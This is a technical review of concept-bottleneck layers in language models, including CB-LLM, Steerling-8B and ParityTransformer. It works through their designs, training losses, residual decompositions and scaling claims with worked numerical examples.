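The concept scores are as accurate as one could expect, since a model trained only to classify does about equally well. The quality of the text is less convincing, because the concept layer roughly doubled perplexity on Yelp. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average next-token loss, so lower is better. A perplexity of 13 means the text was about as hard to predict as a series of choices among 13 equally likely tokens.

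Sun and colleagues call the perplexities similar and argue that small differences don't matter, because text that isn't fluent can quickly reach a perplexity of around 500. This is a fair reason to think that the Yelp model writes readable English, but its perplexity is twice the baseline, which is not a small difference. The concept version also had higher perplexity than the baseline on all four datasets with Llama 2 13B and on three of the four with Mistral 7B. Across all three backbones, it did worse in 10 of 12 comparisons.

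The team let each model write without a prompt and had an ordinary Llama 3 score the result, whereas the usual test measures how well a model predicts text that people wrote. One limit of the team's method is that a model can get a good score by writing bland or repetitive sentences. The scores also don't show whether the sentences are true, or whether the model can still answer the questions it could answer before the team added the layer.

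These models are also limited to the datasets' class labels as concepts. Sun and colleagues point out that their automatic scoring could supply more concepts for generation, but they report no test of this.

With so few concepts, nearly everything specific in a sentence has to come through the unlabelled layer. If the DBpedia model got a footballer's date of birth wrong, the concept scores would show only that the entry was about an athlete. CB-LLM showed that a concept layer can work inside a text generator, but it made only a small part of the generator's behaviour readable.

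### Projecting onto concepts and rebuilding the hidden state

Bidusa and Markovitch wanted to keep the original model largely as it was. Their layer has no weights to train. It converts a hidden state into concept scores, then converts the scores back into a hidden state of the same size. The next layer receives this new hidden state in place of the original one.

Let *M* be a table of numbers whose rows are the concept vectors *ĉ*, each of length one. Multiplying *M* by the hidden state *h* gives the scores. To get back, the layer uses the pseudo-inverse of *M*, written *M*⁺:

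rebuilt hidden state = *M*⁺*Mh*

A small example shows why the layer needs a pseudo-inverse. Take a hidden state with three entries and two concepts:

- *h* = (1, 2, 2)
- "Food" = (1, 0, 0)
- "Economy" = (0.6, 0.8, 0)

The score for "Food" is 1, and the score for "Economy" is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. Multiplying each concept vector by its score and adding the results gives (2.32, 1.76, 0), which does not recover even the first two entries of *h*. The two vectors overlap, so the sum counts their shared part twice.

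The pseudo-inverse corrects for the overlap by finding amounts *a* of "Food" and *b* of "Economy" that reproduce both scores:

*a* + 0.6*b* = 1

0.6*a* + *b* = 2.2

The solution is *a* = −0.5 and *b* = 2.5, and the rebuilt state is (1, 2, 0). The first two entries are now right, but the third is lost because both concepts have a zero in that position.

The experiments used all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small network with six layers and hidden states of 384 entries. With 100 concepts, the rebuilt state can keep at most 100 independent directions out of 384. The later layers were trained on full hidden states, so Bidusa and Markovitch retrain them to compensate for the loss, a step they call welding. They run the same text through the original and altered models, and adjust the altered model's later layers to bring its internal states close to the original's at every subsequent stage.

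The earlier layers stay frozen because they produced the concept vectors, and changing those layers would make the scores meaningless. Freezing them also means that the scores describe what the original model had learned, unlike CB-LLM's scores. Welding took 15 passes through the training text, or roughly 5½ to 7½ hours on a single graphics processor.

The researchers tested the concept layer between the network's fifth and sixth layers, with concepts chosen either from general text or from the dataset in question. On top, they used either a classifier newly trained for each altered model or one reused from the original model. Each cell below gives the accuracy, then the share of texts on which the altered model agreed with the original.

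| Model | AG News | Yelp | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.63% | 90.78% | 98.25% |
| General concepts, new classifier | 91.78% / 95.57% | 90.44% / 94.28% | 98.39% / 98.86% |
| Dataset's concepts, new classifier | 91.86% / 95.89% | 90.84% / 94.43% | 98.32% / 98.80% |
| General concepts, reused classifier | 90.91% / 95.92% | 87.66% / 91.51% | 98.06% / 98.91% |
| Dataset's concepts, reused classifier | 90.92% / 96.14% | 89.50% / 94.41% | 98.09% / 98.96% |

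Agreement ranged from about 93% to 99% with new classifiers and from 91% to 99% with reused ones. These ranges include versions with a second concept layer one step earlier in the network.

Accuracy barely changed with the new classifiers, but with the dataset's own concepts, the original and altered models disagreed on 5.57% of Yelp reviews. Yelp has only two classes, so exactly one model is right whenever they disagree. Since accuracy stayed about the same, the altered model must have corrected the original on about 2.8% of all reviews and made new mistakes on another 2.8%. The original got 9.2% wrong, so the altered model corrected nearly a third of its mistakes. Some of these changes may come from training a second classifier, which would probably disagree with the first on a few reviews even without a concept layer.

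High accuracy also doesn't show that the concept names are right. In the three-entry example, any two non-parallel concept vectors in the plane of "Food" and "Economy" give the same rebuilt state, (1, 2, 0). In general, the rebuilt state depends on the space that the 100 vectors span, not on the individual vectors or their names. Bidusa and Markovitch don't report a comparison with 100 random directions, which would show how much of the accuracy depends on using real concepts.

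The names matter when somebody edits a score. In the example, halving the "Economy" score to 1.1 before rebuilding gives (1, 0.625, 0), which has the new "Economy" score and still has a "Food" score of 1. The calculation works less well when two concepts are nearly the same, like the "Sports by decade" and "Sport by decade" that the search picked for AG News. Suppose two such vectors have a similarity of 0.99 and both scores are 1. Halving only one score makes the layer combine about +25 times one vector with −25 times the other, and the rebuilt state becomes more than three times as long as before. The later layers would have seen few states like that in training. Bidusa and Markovitch acknowledge that overlapping concepts can make the conversion unstable.

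Bidusa and Markovitch's method is still untested on generative models, which they leave to future work. MiniLM is a sentence embedding model, like the one Sun and colleagues used for labelling, and does not generate text. The bottleneck would also be much tighter in a larger model. A hundred directions are 26% of MiniLM's 384 dimensions, but only 2.4% of the 4,096 in Llama 3 8B. Keeping the same proportion would take more than 1,000 concepts. A generative model also takes its own earlier output as input, so a small error at one word can affect the rest of the text.

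### Later attempts with generative models

Ranjbar and colleagues' gated concept adapters give some idea of what happens when predictions over a full vocabulary must pass through a narrow layer with no unlabelled layer beside it. The method attaches small read-outs to several layers of a trained model. The hidden states continue through the network as before, but the final prediction uses only the read-outs' scores. Training doesn't use concept labels, so language models afterwards propose a name for each unit from the phrases that activate it most strongly.

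To test a generative model, the researchers blanked out one verb in each English sentence and had a Qwen model fill it in from its whole vocabulary. The read-outs produced 64 concept scores at each of 12 layers, or 768 in all. The comparison model had the same fine-tuning but no concept scores.

| Measure | With concept scores | Without |
|---|---|---|
| First choice correct | 50.8% | 52.7% |
| Correct word among first ten choices | 80.9% | 86.8% |
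| First choice correct, auxiliary verbs | 65.6% | 64.3% |
| First choice correct, other verbs | 38.8% | 43.4% |

The bottleneck did not lower the score on auxiliary verbs such as "is" and "have", where grammar often determines the answer. It lowered the score by 4.5 points on ordinary verbs, where the model needs more exact information about meaning. Open-ended generation involves choosing many names, numbers and nouns, and the bottleneck might make those choices worse too, but the experiment tested only one missing word at a time.

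The scores drove the predictions. Removing the ones that most supported the right word changed the model's top prediction in 36% of cases, compared with 3% for random removal. But about 546 of the 768 scores were active in a typical sentence, which is far too many for a person to read.

Ranjbar and colleagues also compared ways of attaching their layer, using RoBERTa and a task with 28 emotions. They measured macro-F1, which combines missed and false detections and averages the result over the emotions; a perfect score is 1. Ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 0.523. Training the backbone and the read-outs together gave 0.459, and adding read-outs to a frozen RoBERTa with no earlier training on the task gave 0.380. Fine-tuning RoBERTa first, freezing it and then adding the read-outs gave 0.509. In this test, it was better to finish the ordinary training before adding the concept layer. That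 order also leaves the fine-tuned model intact, so the scores describe a model someone might be using.

Another way to protect a trained model is to add the concepts so gently that they have no effect at first. *The Illusion of Control* (2026) describes a text generator in which concept values adjust the hidden state at every block of the network, instead of only at the end:

new hidden state = (1 + *s*) × *h* + *b*

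Small networks compute *s* and *b* from the concepts. Both start at zero, so training begins with the original model's behaviour and changes it gradually. Training was still unstable with Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a fairly small model, so the researchers had to switch to a simpler version that only adds to the hidden state.

*Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) covers a larger system, LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answers questions about images. The researchers added units for chosen concepts to a sparse autoencoder, and it scored higher than an ordinary one on both interpretability and steering. But the concepts came from a list for image recognition, so they cover what is in a picture and not the knowledge the language model uses to write its answer.

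## Training a model with a concept layer from the start

Some researchers have added concept layers to finished models. A developer can instead put the layer in place before training starts, so that the backbone and the concepts develop together. Guide Labs argues that constraints such as a concept layer work best while a model is still forming its internal representations, because fine-tuning only restructures what is already there. However, testing the idea at full size takes a whole pretraining run, and a layer that hurts prediction would weaken the model at everything it does.

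### A forerunner for proteins

*Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design* (Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) describes a protein language model with a built-in concept layer. Two of the researchers, Aya Ismail and Julius Adebayo, co-founded Guide Labs. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as letters, so a model can learn to fill in missing letters much as other models fill in missing words. The team built the model, CB-pLM, in four sizes, from 24 million to 3 billion parameters, with 718 concepts. Software can calculate some of these concepts, such as molecular weight, exactly from the sequence, so their labels are more reliable than any concept labels for ordinary text.

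CB-pLM predicts a value for each concept from a summary of the whole protein and multiplies each value by a learned vector. A second, unlabelled channel carries information about each position. A single linear layer uses both to score the candidates for the missing amino acid.

The team measured perplexity on 10,000 antibodies and concluded that the concept layer caused no significant loss of quality.

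| Model | 24M | 150M | 650M | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-pLM | 4.29 | 3.20 | 2.48 | 2.50 |
| Same data, properties given as input | 4.57 | 2.62 | – | – |
| Same, but also trained to predict the properties | 4.07 | 2.74 | – | – |
| ESM2, another group's model | – | 4.84 | 3.41 | 3.01 |

The evidence for this is weaker than it appears. At 150 million parameters, CB-pLM did worse than both models trained on the same data, although those models had the advantage of receiving some of the protein's properties as input. At the two larger sizes, CB-pLM was compared only with ESM2, which differs from it in other ways besides lacking a concept layer. CB-pLM also stopped improving between 650 million and 3 billion parameters.

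The layer made the model easier to control. The researchers masked up to 5% of a protein's amino acids, changed the value of one concept and had the model fill in the masked ones. The corresponding property changed about three times as much as it did with the models that take properties as input.

### A backbone that fills in blanks

Steerling-8B applies a similar plan to ordinary text, with 8 billion parameters and far more concepts. Guide Labs published *Steerling-8B* (2026) with the model's weights in February, and a technical report in June. The report includes answers from a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. By 18 June, Guide Labs had listed a post on a platform called Clarity, but none on a newer Steerling model.

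Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in blanks instead of predicting words from left to right. Given "So ___ and thanks ___", for example, it has to predict "long" and "for". The training program divides the text into blocks of 64 tokens and masks a different share of each. Within a block, the model can use words on both sides of a gap, but not words in later blocks.

The model writes text one block at a time. Each block starts as 64 masks, and the model fills in some of them on each pass until none are left. It can store its calculations for finished blocks, as left-to-right models do, which keeps generation reasonably fast.

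Guide Labs chose this design partly because it trains the model to represent missing information. A researcher can then test how much a word in the prompt influenced the answer by replacing the word with a mask and comparing the results. An ordinary model isn't trained on masks, so its output when given one may mean little. The design also lets the model fill in several tokens at once, which suits concepts because they usually span a phrase, and the model can express them anywhere in the block.

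The concept layer doesn't depend on any of this, however. Guide Labs has also trained small left-to-right models with the same layer.

### From hidden state to named contributions

At each position, the backbone produces a hidden state *h* of 4,096 numbers. Steerling-8B splits *h* into three parts before calculating the logits:

*h* = known part + unknown part + residual

A small network called the known head takes *h* as input and gives each of the 33,732 Atlas concepts a score between 0 and 1. Each concept has an embedding, a learned list of 4,096 numbers. The known part is the sum of these embeddings, each multiplied by its concept's score. An unknown head computes the unknown part in the same way from 101,196 unlabeled units, three for every named concept. The residual is *h* minus the known and unknown parts.

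In the earlier toy example, *h* = (2, 1), the word "all" has the weights (1, 0.5), and its logit is 2.5. Suppose there is one known concept, "Gratitude", with a score of 0.9 and the embedding (1, 0), and one unknown unit with a score of 0.5 and the embedding (2, 1).

| Part | Value | Contribution to the logit of "all" |
|---|---|---|
| Known: 0.9 × (1, 0) | (0.9, 0) | 0.90 |
| Unknown: 0.5 × (2, 1) | (1, 0.5) | 1.25 |
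| Residual | (0.1, 0.5) | 0.35 |
| Total | (2, 1) | 2.50 |

The last step only multiplies and adds, so a reader can see that "Gratitude" supplied exactly 0.9 of the 2.5. In normal use, the concept layer leaves the hidden state and the total unchanged, because the residual always makes up the difference. To keep the model from relying on the residual, the training program drops it at random, 10% of the time at first and 30% later.

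Giving each unknown unit its own list of 4,096 numbers would add about 414 million parameters, so Guide Labs builds all the lists from 256 shared patterns, which takes about 27 million. In the last stage of training, it limits each prediction to the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest unknown units. That leaves at most 160 contributions to read for each word, plus the residual.

### Learning from labels for whole chunks

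Because Atlas labels whole chunks and not words, Guide Labs doesn't compare the label with the score at each word. It treats each score as the probability that the concept is present at that word, and calculates the probability that it occurs at least once in the chunk:

chunk score = 1 − (1 − *k*₁) × (1 − *k*₂) × (1 − *k*₃) × …

Here *k*₁ is the concept's score at the first word, and so on. For example, let the chunk be "She voted early", with the label "Elections", and let the scores for that concept be 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2. The chunk score is

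1 − 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.856

The loss is the negative logarithm of 0.856, or 0.16. It is low because the high score for "voted" is nearly enough on its own. If the loss instead required a high score at every word, it would average 1.38 and would train the model to give even "She" a high score for elections. If the chunk didn't have the label, the loss would be the negative logarithm of 1 − 0.856, or 1.94, and training would lower all three scores.

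The formula works less well on long chunks. Guide Labs' chunks of web text are about 150 tokens long. If "Elections" scored 0.02 at every token, the chunk score would be 0.95 and the loss only 0.05, even though no word would stand out. So the concept loss alone doesn't make the model locate the concept. The prediction loss may help, since a concept is more useful if it is active where it affects the wording. Guide Labs also did some later training with labels for individual tokens to improve steering.

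Missing labels cause another problem, because the loss counts an unlabelled concept as absent. If the annotator misses the sarcasm in a chunk, training lowers the sarcasm score on that chunk. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), an earlier account of the design, gives the same loss, although it classes unlabelled concepts as unknown. The effect depends on how many labels are missing. Guide Labs' main quality check doesn't measure that, because it only rates the labels that the annotator assigned.

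The full training loss adds two terms to the concept loss and the prediction loss. These terms train the unknown head to cover what the labels leave out without repeating what the labels cover.

### Teacher forcing

At the start of training, the known head's scores are little better than random, so the output layer would learn from noise. The prediction loss can also cause leakage by pushing a concept's score to carry any information that helps predict the missing words.

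Koh and colleagues' independent training avoided both problems by using the true labels throughout. Guide Labs also replaces the predicted scores with true labels, a technique known as teacher forcing, but only some of the time. At first, the training program always builds the known part from the true labels. The probability of doing so falls to 50% by the middle of pretraining and stays there until the final stage, when it falls to zero because a user's text comes without labels and the model will have to rely on its own scores.

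Guide Labs tested this schedule on a 1.5-billion-parameter backbone. Letting the probability fall to zero early did not affect the model's general ability, but it made the concepts worse. A language model rated how well the words each concept promotes fitted the concept's name, from 1 to 5. The ratings stalled at about 2.6, compared with 3.7 when the probability stayed at 50%.

### The training run

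Pretraining covered 1.2 trillion tokens and took about 21 days on 320 A100 graphics processors. The score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, peaked around the middle of the run and then fell by about a quarter. Guide Labs blames the masking schedule, which began by blanking out about 20% of the text and ended at about 80%, leaving the model little context. In an earlier small trial, this schedule had looked slightly better than a uniform one.

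Training on another 150 billion tokens, with uniform masking and more mathematics and code, recovered much of the lost performance. The MMLU score rose from 29.8% to 46.4% (guessing would give 25%). The score on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, rose from 14.0% to 44.4%.

Guide Labs then compared the model with other open models of about the same size, released from 2023 to early 2025. It reports each model's average score on seven tests. Two of these are math tests, GSM8K and the harder MATH. The last column below shows the average of the other five.

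| Model | Training compute | All seven tests | Without mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 | 61.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | about 2× | 48.2 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3 | 64.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8 | 66.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3 | 76.9 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 60.4 | 70.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | about 16× | 60.0 | 71.1 |

Guide Labs says that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of these models on average, even though they used 2 to 16 times as much compute. That is a fair description of the average, since the six models' mean score is 57.8 and Steerling-8B's score is 11% lower. Compared with individual models, Steerling-8B ranges from 7% above Llama 2 to 23% below OLMo 2.

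Guide Labs also says that Steerling-8B outperforms models trained with comparable compute. It does score higher than Llama 2 and DeepSeek, but only because of the arithmetic problems, which its last stage of training had prepared it for. Without the two mathematical tests, it trails both by more than two points. LLaDA is the most similar to Steerling-8B in design, since it too learns by filling in blanks. It also used about twice as much compute as Steerling-8B and scored ten points higher.

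These comparisons don't show how much the concept layer lowers performance, because the models also differ in their training data and schedules. Measuring that would require an 8-billion-parameter model trained the same way without the layer, which Guide Labs hasn't reported. It made that comparison only with much smaller models.

### Is the cost small and fixed?

The concept layer holds about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters and, by Guide Labs' formula, adds about 3% to the computation per token. Both percentages shrink as models grow, because the number of concepts stays the same while the backbone gets wider and deeper. In the smallest test model, which had a backbone of about 10 million parameters, the layer held 89% of the model's parameters.

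The harder question is whether a model with the layer predicts text less well for the same compute. Guide Labs trained four families of models: left-to-right and diffusion, each with and without a concept layer. For each of several compute budgets, it trained models of different sizes and estimated the lowest loss that the budget could buy. It then fitted a power law to the results:

lowest loss = *a* × *C*^α

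*C* is the training compute, counted in arithmetic operations, and α is the exponent. On a graph with logarithmic scales this is a straight line with slope α. If two lines have the same slope, one loss is always the same percentage above the other.

Guide Labs concluded that the concept layer worsens performance by "a small fixed offset", with parallel lines for models with and without the layer. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo had already called it a fixed tax in 2025. The fitted numbers don't quite support this. The table gives each estimate with its 90% interval. The size exponent describes how fast the best model size grows with compute. The floor, which comes from a separate formula, is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute.

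| Family | Loss exponent | Size exponent | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 0.528 (0.503 to 0.551) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Left-to-right with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 0.621 (0.571 to 0.707) | 1.19 (0.61 to 1.36) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 0.632 (0.541 to 0.707) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.074 to −0.070) | 0.503 (0.442 to 0.598) | 1.94 (1.00 to 2.10) |

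In both pairs, the models with concepts improve faster with compute, and the intervals for the loss exponents don't overlap. For each tenfold increase in compute, their loss falls by about 2% relative to ordinary left-to-right models and 4% relative to ordinary diffusion models, so the gap narrows with scale. But Guide Labs attributes the steeper slope to the smallest models, whose library of concepts was far too big for them. If that is right, the gap narrows because the library's size matters less as models grow, and we can infer little from the slopes about large models.

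The floors are a reason to be cautious about these fits. Taken literally, they mean that a model with a concept layer would eventually predict text much better than one without, and it is hard to see why an added constraint would do that. The floor also depends heavily on how the loss is estimated. For the ordinary diffusion models alone, it ranged from 1.9 to 3.4 across the four methods Guide Labs used.

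The size exponent rose for left-to-right models and fell for diffusion models. These shifts would matter to anyone planning a large model, though Guide Labs calls them small. When the budget grows from 10²⁰ operations to the 7.6 × 10²² used for Steerling-8B, the ordinary diffusion fit implies a model 66 times as large, and the fit with concepts implies one 28 times as large. The second figure is somewhat uncertain because an appendix to the report gives the exponent as 0.686 in its text and 0.503 in its table. With 0.686, the model would be 95 times as large.

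The range of compute is also narrower than the "three orders of magnitude" Guide Labs describes. The budgets ran from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations for ordinary models and from 10¹⁹ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ for models with concepts. Together they span a factor of about 50, and the two ranges overlap only across a factor of ten. Steerling-8B used 760 times as much compute as the largest budget for an ordinary model.

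That leaves the size of the gap at equal compute. Guide Labs plots the losses but doesn't state the gap as a number, and the word "small" is hard to interpret without one. Loss falls so slowly with compute that a modest gap can be expensive to close. With the exponent of −0.060 for ordinary left-to-right models, the conversion is

extra compute = (1 + gap)^(1/0.060)

| Gap in loss | Compute needed, relative to an ordinary model with the same loss |
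|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 times |
| 5% | 2.3 times |
| 10% | 4.9 times |

So a layer that holds only 4% of the parameters could still double the cost of reaching a given loss.

Guide Labs' other evidence is a forecast of Steerling-8B's loss, based on the small diffusion models with concepts. Its preferred formula predicted 2.61, a straight-line extrapolation predicted 2.25, and the actual loss was 2.72. This is decent evidence that developers can plan such models, but it doesn't show how an ordinary model would have done with the same compute. The preferred formula's error of 0.11 is about 4% of the predicted loss, and a gap of that size between the two kinds of model would be equivalent to a roughly twofold difference in compute.

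The experiments show no sign that the penalty grows with model size within the range where both kinds of model were tested. They don't establish that it is constant, or how large it is at 8 billion parameters. The masking schedule is a reason for caution, since it also seemed to work in small models but caused problems in the large one.

### A bottleneck at every layer

Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, tried a more intrusive design and found a much larger penalty. In each layer of a transformer, attention moves information between positions, and then a block called an MLP processes each position separately. Their ParityTransformer passes the input to every MLP through a sparse bottleneck, which keeps only a limited number of active features from a very large dictionary.

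As with a sparse autoencoder, the features have no preset labels. The difference is that the model trains with the bottleneck in place, so its MLPs can use only what the features carry. (Attention still reads the full hidden state. The team tried a bottleneck there too and found the features harder to interpret.)

In one test, adding a learned dictionary at every layer expanded a model from 205 million parameters to 3.4 billion and made training 16 times slower. To avoid this, the team calculated each feature's direction from the feature's number instead of storing it. To get the sign of each entry in the direction, the program writes the number in binary and counts the ones in a chosen subset of the digits. The sign is plus if the count is even and minus if it is odd. Feature 5, for example, is 101 in binary, so the first and last digits together give a plus, and the first digit alone gives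 a minus. Each entry uses a different subset, and the team chose the subsets so that any two directions are almost perpendicular.

The model searches the dictionary in levels to find the active features without checking every entry. It scores a first group of features, then scores only the features linked to the highest-scoring ones.

Mack and colleagues trained their models on 20 billion tokens and checked how many tokens an ordinary (dense) model of the same shape needed to reach nearly the same loss.

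| Model, with two search levels | Tokens, dense | Tokens, ParityTransformer | Ratio | Time per token | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 200 million parameters | 2.13 billion | 20 billion | 9.4 | × 1.47 | 13.8 times |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 3.0 billion | 20 billion | 6.7 | × 1.22 | 8.1 times |

The paper reports that the ParityTransformer needs 8 to 14 times as much training compute as a dense model. It gives this range for the 1.3-billion-parameter scale, but the range matches the totals for the two model sizes, which would mean that the larger model needs about 8 times as much. A smaller model with three search levels needs about 19 times as much. The ratio may also change with longer training, since the larger dense model had seen only about 2.3 tokens per parameter when it matched the ParityTransformer, while Steerling-8B saw about 170.

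In return, the model's features have more effect on its behaviour than those of sparse autoencoders on a dense model. On three standard tasks, such as choosing the right pronoun for a name, researchers could flip the model's answer by editing fewer features. But the features scored lower than the autoencoders' when a language model tried to explain them. Mack and colleagues see their design as a middle way between dense models and models in which most weights are zero. They cite an estimate that the latter take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train as dense models.

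### Why the two costs differ

The 4% figure is a share of parameters, while the figure of 8 to 14 times is the compute needed to reach the same loss, so the two can't be compared directly. A comparable compute figure for Steerling-8B would have to come from the gap that Guide Labs doesn't state. The two designs probably still differ a great deal in how much extra compute they need, because they restrict the model to very different degrees.

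Steerling-8B's concept layer comes after all 32 layers of the backbone. Those layers can compute in whatever way gives the best predictions, and the concept layer only has to express their output in terms of concepts. The 1.3-billion-parameter ParityTransformer instead applies a bottleneck 24 times, and each MLP can use only what the preceding bottleneck passes on. ParityTransformer's feature directions are also fixed in advance, whereas Steerling-8B learns an embedding for each concept.

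The ParityTransformer also differs from Steerling-8B in that it discards whatever its active features don't capture. Steerling-8B adds this back as the residual. When Guide Labs removed the residual from a 1.5-billion-parameter test model, the loss rose at once and never recovered. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% with the residual.

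This is hard to reconcile with Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo's results from 2025. Their version had no residual, yet they reported that models with and without the concept layer scored almost the same on five tests. The unknown units may explain the difference. The 2025 version gave each unit its own embedding, while the later test built them all from 256 shared patterns. With so few patterns, the unknown part can't reproduce most of what a hidden state of 2,304 numbers might contain, so the test model lost much more information when the residual was removed.

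## What the named concepts leave out

CB-LLM's unlabelled layer, like Steerling-8B's unknown units and residual, carries information that the named concepts can't. A reader can see how much an unlabelled channel contributed to a word, but not what that contribution means.

### Splitting one word's score

Suppose Steerling-8B has to fill the blank in "The capital of Australia is ___". Treat each city's name as a single token, and let the logits break down as follows (the concepts and numbers are invented):

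| Part | "Canberra" | "Sydney" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known: "Australian places" | 2.0 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| Known: "Capital cities" | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Unknown units | 4.2 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Residual | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Total logit | 8.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

A difference of 2.0 makes "Canberra" about 7.4 times as probable as "Sydney". The two named concepts supply 3.0 of the 8.0 points for "Canberra", but they supply nearly as much for "Sydney", so they account for only 0.2 of the 2.0-point lead. In this example, the named concepts explain why the model was considering Australian cities, but very little of why it chose the right one.

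Unknown units can still be readable. Guide Labs names them afterwards by looking at the words each one promotes, which is how it found the unit for British spelling. It also calculated a coherence score for every concept from the model's own numbers. The scores centre around 0.35 to 0.45 for known concepts and 0.20 to 0.30 for unknown ones, with a lot of overlap. A language model that read the top words rated both groups at about 7 or 8 out of 10 for crispness. However, nothing in training ties an unknown unit to the name somebody later gives it, and Guide Labs makes much the same complaint about sparse autoencoders.

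### Why the parts always add up

Because the residual is defined as whatever remains, the three parts add up to *h* no matter what the known and unknown parts contain. In the earlier toy example, *h* was (2, 1) and the logit of "all" was 2.5. The concept "Gratitude" had the embedding (1, 0) and supplied 0.9 of that. Here is the same split with an arbitrary embedding, (0, −2), in its place:

| Part | Value | Contribution to the logit of "all" |
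|---|---|---|
| "Gratitude": 0.9 × (0, −2) | (0, −1.8) | −0.90 |
| Unknown unit | (1, 0.5) | 1.25 |
| Residual | (1, 2.3) | 2.15 |
| Total | (2, 1) | 2.50 |

The split is still exact, although "Gratitude" now pushes "all" down for no reason. An untrained concept layer would also give an exact split. In normal use, a developer could delete the finished layer and send *h* straight to the output, and the model would write the same text.

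Editing a concept score changes the logit only if the program keeps the old residual. Suppose a developer sets the original "Gratitude" score to zero. The logit falls from 2.5 to 1.6 if the program keeps the old residual, but stays at 2.5 if the program recalculates it, because the new residual offsets the edit.

Guide Labs warns that if the residual held most of the predictive capacity, the split would be "algebraically exact but practically vacuous". Several parts of the training procedure are meant to prevent this.

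### Shrinking the residual

One method, dropout, removes the residual at random during training. In the Canberra example, removing it cuts the lead of "Canberra" over "Sydney" from 2.0 to 1.4, so "Canberra" becomes only 4.1 times as probable as "Sydney". This raises the prediction loss, so training moves useful information out of the residual and into the other parts.

The reconstruction loss trains the unknown head to capture the part of *h* that the labeled concepts don't account for. The target for the unknown part is *h* minus the sum of the labeled concepts' embeddings, and the loss is the squared distance between the unknown part and this target. In the toy example with its original embedding, the label "Gratitude" gives a known part of (1, 0), so the target is (2, 1) − (1, 0) = (1, 1). The unknown part is (1, 0.5), so the loss is 0.25. If training moved the unknown part to (1, 1),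 the residual would shrink from (0.1, 0.5) to (0.1, 0).

Neither device requires the information to end up in a named concept. The reconstruction loss pushes everything the labels don't cover into the unknown head, so a shrinking residual may mean only that information has moved from one unnamed channel to another.

### Keeping named topics out of the unlabelled channels

An unlabelled channel can also duplicate the named concepts. If some unknown units also encode sport, the "sport" score understates how much the topic matters, and lowering that score won't remove sport from the text.

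Sun and colleagues deal with this in CB-LLM by training a classifier against the language model. The classifier predicts the text's concept from the unlabelled layer alone. One loss, *L_d*, trains the classifier to predict more accurately. The other, *L_e*, trains the language model to make the classifier's predictions as uncertain as possible, as measured by entropy. With four news topics, a confident prediction of 0.97 for one topic and 0.01 for each of the others has an entropy of 0.17, while 0.25 for each topic has the maximum entropy of 1.39. As the classifier improves, the language model has to remove fainter traces of the topic.

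The team also trained models without the classifier and compared their steerability, which is the share of generated texts that fell in the category whose score the researchers had raised.

| Dataset | Concepts | With the classifier | Without it | Random category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 2 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| DBpedia | 14 | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.07 |

The model lost more than half of its steerability on Yelp and about four fifths on DBpedia, measured from the level of a random category. This is good evidence that unlabelled channels pick up the named concepts unless training prevents it. But the classifier can only remove traces it can detect, and these models have at most 14 concepts.

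Steerling-8B has 33,732, and Guide Labs uses a simpler penalty, the independence loss. It is based on covariance, which measures whether two numbers tend to rise and fall together. The loss takes every pairing of an entry in the known part with an entry in the unknown part, squares their covariance over a batch of tokens and adds up the results:

independence loss ∝ sum over all *i*, *j* of cov(known*ᵢ*, unknown*ⱼ*)²

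The table shows one entry of the known part at four tokens, with two possible entries of the unknown part (all invented).

| Entry | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Covariance with the known entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | |
| Unknown, twice the known entry | −4 | −2 | 2 | 4 | 6.67 |
| Unknown, the known entry squared | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The penalty detects the doubled copy but not the squared one, even though the known entry completely determines both. Guide Labs chose a linear measure because the layer adds its parts together and the output layer is also linear. The measure is reasonable given how the logits are computed, but it doesn't show that the unknown part contains no information about the named concepts.

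During pretraining, the independence loss stayed low for about two thirds of the run, then rose sharply to a peak of around 2.7. Guide Labs attributes the rise to heavy masking late in the run and the growing use of predicted scores in place of true labels. For the last stage of training, Guide Labs added a second term that penalises covariance between the known part and the residual. The measured loss between the known and unknown parts fell from 1.907 to 1.546.

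The loss of 1.546 is hard to interpret. Halving every number in both parts would cut it to a sixteenth without making the parts any less related, so it can't be read as a percentage of overlap. Guide Labs' ablations on its 1.5-billion-parameter model also didn't include a run without the independence loss, so there is no equivalent of CB-LLM's result.

### How much the concepts carry

Guide Labs' main measure of whether the layer matters is the concept contribution score. For each predicted token, it compares the sizes of the three contributions to the logit, ignoring their signs:

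concept contribution = (|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

Steerling-8B's concept layer accounts for an average of 0.876 of its predictions on held-out text, up from 0.851 before the last stage of training. By this measure, the residual accounts for about an eighth of the typical prediction, so the model does not bypass its concept layer entirely.

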